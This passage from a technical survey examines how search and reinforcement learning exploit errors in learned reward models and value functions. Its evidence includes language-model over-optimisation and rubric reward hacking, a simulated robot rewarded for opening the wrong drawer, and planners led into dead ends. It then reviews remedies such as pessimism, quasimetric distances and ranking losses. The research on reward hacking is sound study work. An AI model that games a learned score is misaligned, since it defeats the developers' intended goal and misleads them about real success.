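The constants α and β differ between the methods. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means that over-optimisation sets in sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

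Larger reward models had a smaller β for both methods. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The same problem arises in planning when the search finds states or imagined images unlike those in the planner's recordings.

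We can't use the distance d to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n for the same gain. CEM starts by selecting from random samples, as best-of-n does, but then keeps moving the distribution, as reinforcement learning does, so its sample count probably understates how strongly it optimises the score.

A language model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rises and then falls as the number of answers grows, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). But *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possible patterns: the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and then rise. The rise and fall in Gao's curves therefore need not occur with every learned score. The effect of more samples also differed between tasks in the tests of CEM.

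### How much data a reward model needs

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. More data raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. Four passes through the same data instead of one made no difference, but four times as much data helped substantially. The 2,000 threshold can't be applied to planners, because a step count contains more information than a choice between two answers.

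Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the amount of data with the amount of search. In their simplified model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain over the initial policy can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the probability that a given answer suits a new prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the data can't distinguish between answers outside the comparisons. The best that anyone can do is therefore to pick the best of about 2pM known answers, and the maximum of that many normal values grows with the square root of the logarithm, as it does in the optimizer's curse.

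The smaller of the two terms in the formula sets the limit, so with little data, more search soon stops helping. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n, so the number of candidates worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to M. However, the gain grows very slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%.

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and picked from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The formula fitted the highest true reward well, explaining 99.2% of the variation for their smallest reward model. A plain logarithm did almost as well at 99.0%, while a straight line explained 57.1%. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the true rewards. A developer or planner with only the learned score can't tell where the peak is. The assumption of independent rewards also fits plans in a maze poorly,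 because they share routes and obstacles.

### Search in mathematical reasoning

Language models that solve maths problems step by step provide a closer comparison with planning. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) used beam search over partial solutions. One of the scoring models, an outcome value model, is a value function because it estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to the correct answer. In each round, the language model writes eight continuations of every partial solution in the beam, and the search keeps the highest-scoring eighth of all continuations.

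They compared this search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes the same number of complete solutions without guidance. They counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was correct. The table shows the search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH benchmark.

| Problems | With 1 complete solution | With 32 complete solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
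| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Hardest level, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Yu and colleagues found that 77% to 89% of failed searches had discarded every promising partial solution in some round, across all the models and benchmarks they analysed. They identified promising partial solutions by having the model complete each candidate several times and checking for a correct answer. Their measurements, which cover thousands of selections, show a beam losing the right plan in the same way as in the made-up grid example.

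Widening the beam usually still improved the search, but more slowly than repeated sampling improved, whereas Gao and colleagues measured a fall. Generating more continuations while keeping the beam at eight was closer to over-optimisation, since it didn't help and sometimes lowered the number of solved problems. The comparison also favours repeated sampling, because it leaves out the step in which a user has to recognise the correct solution among the 32.

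Choosing continuations at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, kept a promising one more often than always taking the highest-scoring ones. The improvement reached 11.8 percentage points on a difficulty level left out of training. Yu and colleagues didn't vary the amount of training data for the value model, so their study shows the effect of unfamiliar problems but not of scarce data.

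### Accuracy on ordinary samples

Optimisation changes which cases a score is applied to, but developers usually test the score on samples that were not selected for scoring well. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of models that judge robot behaviour, warns that such tests overstate how useful a score will be for training a policy.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this change in language models trained on checklists. A weak model, GPT-4o-mini, checked which criteria each answer met, and a panel of stronger models provided the reference judgments. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet, by the panel's judgment, rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

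Whether scores err high or low also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), policies exploited scores that were too generous, while scores that were too strict only weakened the training signal. The paper's quantitative result comes from one kind of task and one 4-billion-parameter model. The finding fits the game-map tests, where underestimating distance did more harm than overestimating it.

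### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what optimisation does to the reward models used in robotics. In the main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer when the upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot opens the upper drawer further and fails to open the middle one. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

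They trained this policy by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 attempts per training run, and evaluated each trained policy on the same 512 starting conditions. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The simulator determined the outcomes, so errors in the reward models didn't affect how they were counted.

| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
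| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward (the larger model) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's progress score with its stopping rule | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on altered images (explained below) | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The 95% intervals are about ±3 to 5 points. All five training runs with Robometer's success probability increased both successes and wrong-object failures, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the added failures.

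Testing Robometer's accuracy beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem either. On the initial policy's attempts, its AUROC was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.539, close to chance, for separating successes from wrong-object failures. The overall figure is an average weighted by the share of each type of failure, and wrong-object failures made up only 17%. For the other 83%, mostly attempts that achieved little, the AUROC was about 0.91.

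Robometer's stopping rule did even worse. In a separate set of attempts at the drawer task, it classified 89% of wrong-object failures as successes, but only 73% of real successes. The same rule had produced no false positives in the earlier test with a bowl and a dish rack, so its reliability depends heavily on the task. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer's scores reflected whether a drawer had opened, but not whether it was the intended one. When they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, attempts that opened the middle one still received higher scores.

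They explain the result using a formula for reinforcement learning with a KL-divergence penalty. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each attempt's initial probability by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more frequent if and only if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. On the drawer task, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts.

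Wrong-object failures can become more common without outscoring successes, as long as they outscore the attempts they replace. A rough calculation shows this. The remaining failures must have had an average reward of about 0.18. If every attempt gets the average reward for its kind of outcome and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%. In the real training runs, successes reached about 27% and wrong-object failures 25%.

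Stronger optimisation favours the outcomes with the very highest scores. Luo and colleagues observed this in a more restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer the policy. One training method settled on the highest-scoring patterns, after which wrong-object failures came to dominate and the success rate fell. Over-optimisation in Gao's sense was therefore a later stage of the same process.

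When an outcome becomes more common, it replaces different outcomes in different tasks. In a second task, the robot must stack a red cube on a block while another cube lies nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mostly replaced stacking the right one. In one arrangement, Robometer's average score was 0.67 for stacking the wrong cube and 0.55 for stacking the right one. Luo and colleagues predicted that the error would grow, and it rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In two other arrangements they predicted no growth, and training eliminated the error. The rule predicted the right direction of change in all nine of their main experiments, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

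The drawer result also held on a real robot arm, with 120 attempts per kind of policy. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of attempts with the initial policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with true task completion.

To remove the error, Luo and colleagues returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position in the simulator, then rendered the images again for Robometer to score. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer raised the robot's score. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back didn't help, and optimising less strongly only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. The method requires a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also avoided the error on the real robot.

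Luo and colleagues trained policies and didn't test planners, but a search also shifts its choices towards outcomes with high scores, so a similar rule should hold. When a beam is full of plans that achieve little, an overrated dead end can gain places even if the right plan scores higher. If the beam keeps only two plans, the dead end's effect depends on whether its score is among the highest, as it does under strong optimisation.

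### An early limit on suspicious scores

Video Language Planning (Du et al., 2023) includes a defence against such errors. The planner searches over generated videos and scores them by the predicted number of remaining steps. Du and colleagues noticed that this search could exploit faults in the video model. Some videos showed an object jumping to its target without anything moving it, and others ended on an image that hid the part of the scene that was still wrong. The planner therefore discards any video that raises the score above a fixed threshold.

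A sudden rise in value is suspect because one action can bring the agent at most one step closer to the goal. If the estimated distance falls by five steps after a single action, either the estimates or the predicted images must be wrong. Smaller errors pass this test. In the ledge example, the estimate falls from 3.3 to 2.2 when the agent drops into the enclosed cell, which looks like ordinary progress. A false completion can lower the estimate from 1 to 0, just as a real last step does.

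More search helped Video Language Planning within the range that Du and colleagues tested. When the goal was to arrange blocks in a line, the share of generated plans that showed a completed line rose from 4% with one video per round to 56% with two beams and 16 videos per beam. Even the larger search is small compared with CEM's thousands of samples, and the result doesn't show how much the threshold contributed.

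### Where the comparison breaks down

Premature completion is a false positive of a reward model. The misplaced green star, the corn beside the pot and the wrong drawer are all final outcomes that a model wrongly scores as successes. Research on reward models therefore applies directly to this error in planners.

Dead ends and blocked paths are different because they concern what the agent can still reach. A reward model that scores outcomes perfectly would score the enclosed cell below the ledge and the safe cell with an open route the same, since the agent hasn't reached the goal in either. To prefer the safe cell, the planner needs a forecast of whether the agent can still reach the goal. Value models in mathematical reasoning do make forecasts, so the study by Yu and colleagues is more relevant here than Gao's curves. But a language model can often detect a mistake in its solution and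 start again, whereas a robot can't climb back up the ledge.

The two kinds of score also differ in what counts as the truth. A reward model learns from people's choices, and Gao and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose what only appears to match their intention. Their experiment excludes this problem because a large reward model supplied both the labels and the true reward. The number of steps to a clearly defined goal, by contrast, is a fact. A search can calculate it in a small maze, and a robot can partly test it by acting. More checking can therefore settle whether a path is a dead end, but it can't always settle which of two essays is better.

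Errors also last longer in a trained policy than in a planner. A robot that has learned to open the wrong drawer will keep doing so, even with a corrected reward model, until its developers retrain the policy. A planner uses the corrected value function at its next decision. The planner can also take a new image after each action and detect that an object didn't move as predicted, while best-of-n sampling ends when it has picked an answer.

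However, a planner also selects from new plans each time it replans. In the example where one plan in 1,000 is misleading, ten decisions with 100 new plans each have a combined 63% risk of encountering at least one misleading plan, the same as one decision with 1,000 plans.

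## What helps when no more data can be collected?

A developer who can't collect more recordings can still change how the value function learns from the existing ones and how much the planner relies on it. Nearer targets, averaged demonstrations, repeated completion checks and a cap on sudden rises in the score all work without new data. CureWM needs new data because someone has to run each altered demonstration to see whether it fails. The remaining remedies change the value function, its training examples or how the planner combines its estimates.

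### Lower values for unfamiliar options

Pessimism means lowering the value of anything that the recordings cover poorly. Researchers developed it to counter extrapolation error, the overrating of actions that nobody recorded. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, adds a penalty to the training loss:

α [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, the sum runs over all actions, a_rec is the recorded action, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The highest values dominate the logarithm, so training lowers the values of the actions that look best and raises the value of the recorded one. If an unrecorded step into a trap looks best at some cell, training therefore lowers that step's value.

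Implicit Q-learning, which Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, never evaluates unrecorded actions during training. It fits the value of a state to the values of the actions recorded there, but penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If half of those actions have a value of 1 and half have a value of 0, ordinary regression gives the state a value of 0.5. Weighting underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates gives it 0.9, close to the best recorded action's value of 1.

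Both methods correct temporal-difference training, so they wouldn't change a value function trained on step counts, like Uni-Plan's. With such a function, the developer can add pessimism during planning instead. The developer trains an ensemble of networks with different random starting weights and uses their disagreement as a sign of thin data. When the planner compares outcomes, it subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from each value, or adds it to each estimated distance.

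In this made-up example, four networks estimate the steps to the goal from three neighbouring cells.

| Next cell | True steps | Four estimates | Average | Average + 1 standard deviation | Average + 2 standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pocket surrounded by traps | ∞ | 1, 2, 6, 11 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 12.9 |
| Start of a rarely recorded detour | 6 | 3, 5, 8, 8 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 10.2 |
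| In front of a table that blocks the way | 12 | 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

The plain average leads the agent into the pocket. Adding one standard deviation makes it correctly choose the detour, but adding two makes it reject the detour and walk up to the table. The networks give similar estimates for the cell in front of the table because they all learned the same shortcut from the same recordings, so comparing them doesn't reveal that error. For the same reason, an ensemble can't detect a premature completion if every network relies on the retracted arm. The right penalty is also hard to choose without trial runs in the real environment.

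How much pessimism helps depends on the recordings. Fujimoto and colleagues found severe extrapolation errors in data from a trained expert, who rarely tries a bad action. Bagatella and Martius tested corrections on their exploratory recordings from four environments. They compared TD3, a standard algorithm with no special correction for fixed data, with three alternatives:

- CRR, a method designed for fixed data, which imitates the better recorded actions
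- MBPO, which adds imagined steps from a dynamics model to the training data
- MOPO, which does the same but penalises steps where the dynamics model is uncertain.

Bagatella and Martius tuned each method separately and ran nine random seeds, and none of the three was consistently better than TD3. They suspect that exploration covers the states more evenly than ordinary recordings do, which leaves fewer unfamiliar actions to overrate. Pessimism is therefore more likely to help with demonstrations than with exploratory data.

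### Distances that depend on direction

Another approach restricts which distances the network can represent. A quasimetric is a distance d that is zero from any state to itself and obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), but can differ between the two directions. The true steps-to-goal function always has these properties. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, use a network that can only output quasimetrics. If every action costs one step, their training problem is:

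maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states, subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′

Wang and colleagues compare maximising the learned distance d(s, g) to pulling apart two objects connected by several chains, which stop moving when the shortest chain is taut. The triangle inequality prevents d(s, g) from exceeding the length of any recorded route from s to g, including routes that join pieces of different recordings. Maximising the distance therefore raises it to the length of the shortest route. Wang and colleagues prove that this recovers the true distances exactly if actions have deterministic outcomes, the network can represent every quasimetric and the data cover the states sufficiently.

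In the ledge example, a symmetric distance could place the enclosed cell at most six steps from the goal. A quasimetric has no such limit, because the recorded drop limits only the downward distance, to one step. No recording limits the upward distance, so training increases it as far as the network allows. This works only if the enclosed cell appears in some recording. Training can also make a real route look long if nobody recorded it, so this method is pessimistic too.

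The objective also helps prevent premature completion by moving the last unfinished state up to a full step away from the goal, but this works only if the network can distinguish the two. If two situations look identical in the input, the distance between them is zero. When they lie on opposite sides of a wall, the triangle inequality spreads this error to every route between the two sides.

Wang and colleagues tested their method, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), on MountainCar, in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. They divided position and speed into 160 × 160 cells to calculate the true distances, and collected data from a car acting at random. Of the methods compared, which included CQL and an ensemble of up to 64 CQL networks, only QRL accurately recovered the structure of the true distances both for a single goal and for many goals. On maze tasks with fixed data,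 QRL beat the best competing method by more than 37%.

More recent scores on the OGBench benchmark are mixed. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026), an October preprint, lists average success rates for methods that receive exact states instead of images.

| Task | Implicit Q-learning | QRL | VPFlow (explained below) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering a point mass through mazes | 27.8% | 60.0% | 87.8% |
| Walking a four-legged robot through mazes | 35.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
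| Moving cubes with a robot arm | 27.8% | 1.5% | 42.2% |
| Handling several kinds of object in one scene | 51.0% | 5.0% | 78.0% |
| Solving button puzzles with a robot arm | 36.8% | 0.2% | 51.0% |

QRL did much better than implicit Q-learning in the mazes but almost completely failed with the robot arm, so a method that helps with blocked corridors may not help with arranging objects on a table. One possible reason is that the robot arm data covered a smaller share of the possible states, since several objects can be arranged in far more ways than an agent can be placed in a maze.

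### Search over recorded states

A value function is usually more accurate over short distances than long ones, so a planner can build a long route from short estimates. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, do this with a graph:

1. Estimate the distance between every ordered pair of recorded states.
2. Connect the pairs whose estimated distance is below a limit.
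3. Find the shortest path from the current state to the goal with Dijkstra's algorithm.
4. Head for the next state on that path, using a policy trained to reach nearby goals.

The graph mainly helps with blocked paths. The agent can move away from the goal because its next target lies on the route around the obstacle. In two simple 2D mazes, the policy alone failed to reach distant goals, but it reached goals more than 100 steps away when it followed the graph. Bagatella and Martius later used a similar graph to correct the values themselves.

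This method is vulnerable to errors because it evaluates so many pairs of states. A graph of 1,000 states has 999,000 ordered pairs. If the network wrongly classifies 1% of them as near, the graph contains almost 10,000 false edges. Dijkstra's algorithm favours these edges because it finds the shortest path. A single false edge through a wall can shorten every route between the two sides. Eysenbach and colleagues call such an edge a "wormhole", because following the path would require the agent to teleport.

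They use an ensemble to remove these false edges. If three networks each had the 1% error rate independently, and the planner kept an edge only when all three rated it as short, about one false edge would remain in the whole graph. But networks trained on the same recordings share many errors. Requiring agreement also removes real edges. If each network independently misses 10% of them, the graph loses about 27% of its real edges.

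Eysenbach and colleagues found the ensemble crucial on tasks with camera images. Taking the average of its estimates worked about as well as taking the largest, which is the deliberately pessimistic choice. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from averaging out the errors of individual networks rather than from pessimism.

To handle unreachable states, the modified network outputs a probability for each number of steps to the goal. The last output covers that number of steps or more, including infinity, so the network can represent a dead end without outputting an infinite number. It still needs training examples that show a dead end. The agents collected their own experience while learning, so the results don't show how well the graph works with a small, fixed set of recordings.

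### Rejecting targets that are out of reach

Every waypoint in such a graph is a state the agent has visited. Some planners instead generate their own intermediate targets, which may be impossible to reach. In the sword-and-shield game that Zhao and colleagues built, about 3% of the generated targets were states that can't exist, and about another 5% were real states that the player could no longer reach.

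Zhao and colleagues train a separate network to estimate how far away each target is, and the planner rejects those that look unreachable. To supply examples of unreachable targets, they pair existing states in two new ways:

- They pair a state from one episode with a target from another. If the player took the sword first in one episode and the shield first in the other, the state with only the sword can't lead to the state with only the shield.
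- They pair recorded states with targets that the planner's own generator produces.

Half of the training pairs still come from within a single episode, and each of the two new kinds makes up a quarter. Neither requires further recordings, so a developer could use both with a fixed data set.

Across 20 training runs, the added network reduced the number of plans that relied on impossible targets and improved success in unfamiliar mazes. But the agents took 1.5 million steps during training, so they could find out whether a target was reachable by trying to reach it. With fixed recordings, the network may treat a target as unreachable just because no recorded route leads there.

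Zhao and colleagues warn of this opposite error, in which a planner rejects a reachable target and turns to a riskier one. If the planner rejects every candidate, it has to generate more or explore at random. Random exploration may be acceptable in a game but not for a robot beside a ledge. The method also does not prevent premature completion, because a target the agent wrongly believes it has reached is usually reachable.

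### Training for order instead of size

A planner that compares states only needs to rank them by distance to the goal, but ordinary regression trains the network to predict exact step counts. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) describes an example in which a network predicts every distance along a recorded plan perfectly but gives wrong estimates for neighbouring states off the plan, which leads greedy search away from it.

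Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, train on comparisons instead. For each state on a shortest route, they list the other states that the search could choose at that point. For greedy search, each comparison has the loss

log(1 + exp(h(on) − h(off)))

where h(on) and h(off) are the scores of the state on the route and the alternative, and lower scores are better. In the ledge example, the network rates the safe cell at 4.4 and the enclosed cell at 2.2, which gives a loss of 2.31. Swapping the two scores would reduce it to 0.11. Training therefore pushes the enclosed cell's score above the safe cell's without a label of infinity.

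Chrestien and colleagues compared several losses on planning puzzles. The table shows the share of test problems that greedy best-first search solved. This search always expands the best-scored state found so far, so it can return to an earlier branch.

| Problem | Regression on step counts | Order of states along the route | Comparison with states off the route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ferry | 100% | 100% | 100% |
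| Elevators | 76% | 79% | 85% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes), 6 boxes | 51% | 56% | 71% |
| Maze with teleports, 60 × 60 | 34% | 36% | 48% |
| Sliding puzzle, 7 × 7 | 32% | 35% | 36% |

In Sokoban and the maze, most of the gain came from comparisons with states off the route. Training on the order of recorded states requires only the recordings, but comparing them with states off the route also requires knowing where untried actions lead. A puzzle's rules determine this exactly, but for a robot, the developer has to predict it with a dynamics model. The off-route comparisons also assume that the recorded route is the shortest. If a demonstrator walked past a shortcut, the network would learn to rank the shortcut below the detour.

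Some of these gains came from small training sets. Elevators had only 80 problems, half of them for training. The largest gain there was with A* search, from 36% with regression to 91% with a ranking loss designed for A*. The three grid puzzles had 20,000 training problems each.

Ranking makes it harder to tell when a task is finished. Comparing states on the route with states off it does not rank the states on the route against each other, so an unfinished table can score better than the finished one. A planner that uses such a score needs a separate test for completion. *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (2023) argues that step counts are useful in their own right, much as a driver wants to know the travel time as well as the next turn. A robot with a limited number of steps similarly needs to know how many the task will take.

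A network can also keep the step count as its target but learn it in an ordered form. In *Neural Network Heuristics for Classical Planning*, Ferber, Helmert and Hoffmann trained one output to predict whether the goal is at least one step away, another whether it is at least two steps away, and so on. With this encoding, greedy search solved an average of 92.2% of test problems in seven domains, compared with 80.5% for ordinary regression. It solved only 73.3% when each step count was treated as an unrelated category, so encoding the order of the step counts mattered.

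Ferber and colleagues treat a state as at least n steps from the goal whenever the network's output for "at least n steps" exceeds 0.01. This pushes the estimates towards longer distances. Higher and lower thresholds did worse in preliminary tests. They left out all domains with dead ends because they consider detecting a dead end a qualitatively different problem.

### Predicting value instead of the next state

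The dynamics model can also be trained for the comparison the planner makes. Most world models learn to predict the next image or its vector. In VPFlow, the encoder, dynamics model and value function learn together from a single target, the number of steps between a recorded state and a later state in the same recording. After the dynamics model predicts the effect of some actions, the predicted vector doesn't have to match any target vector, but its estimated value has to match the discounted step count for the real state at that time.

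The value function therefore trains on the kind of input it receives during planning, which addresses the mismatch Singh found between real and predicted frames.

VPFlow also restricts the search. A policy network learns to turn random noise into short action sequences that resemble the recorded ones, and the planner searches over the noise instead of the actions. The planner can still find new combinations, but it is less likely to reach actions for which the learned value function has to extrapolate.

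Hu and Xu report that VPFlow had an average success rate of 63.2% on 17 OGBench data sets with exact states, compared with 32.9% for implicit Q-learning, the best alternative. On 13 data sets with images, VPFlow averaged 37.6% and the best alternative 27.5%, but VPFlow did worse than the best alternative at maze walking (61.0% against 68.2%) and button puzzles (18.3% against 28.2%). Neither comparison includes hierarchical methods, such as HIQL, which choose subgoals first.

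Hu and Xu then trained the dynamics model to predict the next vector instead of the value. Its prediction error fell by a factor of between ten and a hundred million on the four data sets they tested, but success didn't improve on any of them. Success fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on the task with several kinds of object, and from 79.2% to zero on a task of moving one cube, seen through a camera. On the camera task, the encoder had learned vectors that were easy to predict but useless for planning. Models that predict vectors usually include safeguards against this, which VPFlow lacks, so the test makes state prediction look worse than it would in a system designed for it.

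Restricting the search mattered at least as much. Across all 30 data sets, the policy succeeded 28.0% of the time without search. Searching over actions with CEM lowered this to 10.0%, while searching over the noise raised it to 40.2% with CEM and 52.1% with VPFlow's own method. With the same learned values, whether search helped or hurt therefore depended on which actions it could consider.

VPFlow leaves the causes of the three errors in place. Its labels count the recorded agent's steps, including any detours. Every training goal is a state that the recording later reached, so the network never trains on unreachable goals, which Zhao and colleagues warn is a risk. Staying close to recorded actions may keep the agent away from dead ends, but it also makes an unrecorded way around an obstacle harder to find.

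### Labels from failed searches

A planner can produce some of the missing negative examples itself. A search that ends without a solution still explores many states, and the results can be used to correct the values that misdirected it.

In *Graph Value Iteration*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2022) turn a failed search into training labels. They keep the network's estimates for the edge states, which the search found but did not expand. They then work backward, labeling each expanded state with the lowest sum of the steps to an edge state and that edge state's estimate.

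The corridor that runs past the goal shows the effect. Suppose a search that uses the estimates without the wall expands rows 2 to 5 and stops, with row 1 and the gap in the wall at its edge. Working backward from the estimates for those two cells, with path lengths in place of step counts, gives these labels:

| Corridor cell | Original estimate | Label from the failed search | True cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
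| Row 2 | 2.41 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Row 3 | 2.00 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| Row 4 | 2.41 | 5.83 | 5.83 |
| Row 5 | 2.83 | 6.83 | 6.83 |

All four labels are exactly right, although the search never reached the goal. If a search expands every state in an enclosed pocket and finds no exit, the labels for those states stay infinite. The method can therefore address both blocked paths and dead ends.

Feng and colleagues tested training on failed searches with 180 very hard Sokoban puzzles, in which a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Using Monte Carlo tree search and labels from solved puzzles only, their system solved 146. It solved 175 when 60% of the training examples came from failed searches, but only 97 when the share rose to 90%, and none when all the examples came from failed searches. This is probably because the labels from failed searches depend on the network's own estimates at the edge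 of the search, and only a solved puzzle connects those estimates to a known distance.

In *Learning Search Guidance from Failures with Eliminable Edge Sets*, Zeng and Silver learn which moves a search can skip. After a failed search, they keep the shortest path from the start to each state at the edge of the explored area. They mark every other explored move as unnecessary, because the search could have reached the same states at the edge without it. A network learns to recognise unnecessary moves from images of the states before and after each move, and later searches start with the moves the network predicts are necessary.

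In four simulated 3D environments, each with one training problem and nine test problems, the search expanded fewer states with this guidance than a blind search did. These results are preliminary. They also apply only to redundant routes, not dead ends, because every move was reversible.

Zeng and Silver found that the network sometimes ruled out moves unlike any in its training data, which could delay the search or prevent it from finding a solution. They therefore treat every unfamiliar move as necessary. Without this rule, the guided search could do much worse than an unguided one. The rule is the opposite of pessimism, which avoids unfamiliar moves. It makes sense here because the search can try a move in simulation and discard it without risk, whereas a robot that tries a bad move may be unable to go back.

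Both methods depend on knowing exactly where each action leads. If a dynamics model predicts that the agent can walk through a table, a failed search will produce short distances along the blocked path, and the value function will learn them. If the model wrongly predicts that a doorway is blocked, the search will label a good route as a dead end. The search can also require a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues let each best-first search expand up to 20,000 Sokoban states. Uni-Plan takes about six seconds to generate eight images, and at that rate 20,000 would take over four hours.

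None of these experiments measured premature completion separately, so checks on real images remain the better-supported protection against it. The table compares the remedies.

| Remedy | Error addressed | Evidence | Cost or risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic training | Overrated unrecorded actions, including steps into dead ends | No consistent gain on exploratory data in the tests by Bagatella and Martius | Can reject a correct but rarely recorded detour |
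| Ensembles | Any of the three, if the networks don't share the error | Crucial for graph search on images, according to Eysenbach and colleagues | Several networks to train and run, and a penalty that is hard to set |
| Quasimetric distances | Dead ends and blocked paths; in principle also premature completion | 60.0% success in point-mass mazes but 1.5% at moving cubes | Needs broad coverage and predictable outcomes |
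| Graph of recorded states | Blocked paths | Reached goals over 100 steps away in two simple mazes | One false edge can corrupt many routes |
| Rejecting unreachable targets | False goal proximity at dead ends | Fewer impossible plans across 20 runs, with 1.5 million steps of experience each | Can reject reachable targets |
| Ranking losses | Dead ends and blocked paths | Sokoban with six boxes: from 51% to 71% solved | Most of the gain requires knowing where untried actions lead; no signal for completion |
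| Predicting value (VPFlow) | Wrong values for imagined states | 63.2% against 32.9% on 17 data sets, in one preprint | Keeps the recorded agent's detours and trains on no unreachable goals |
| Labels from failed searches | Dead ends and blocked paths | From 146 to 175 of 180 hard Sokoban puzzles | Needs a correct dynamics model, some solved problems and much computation |
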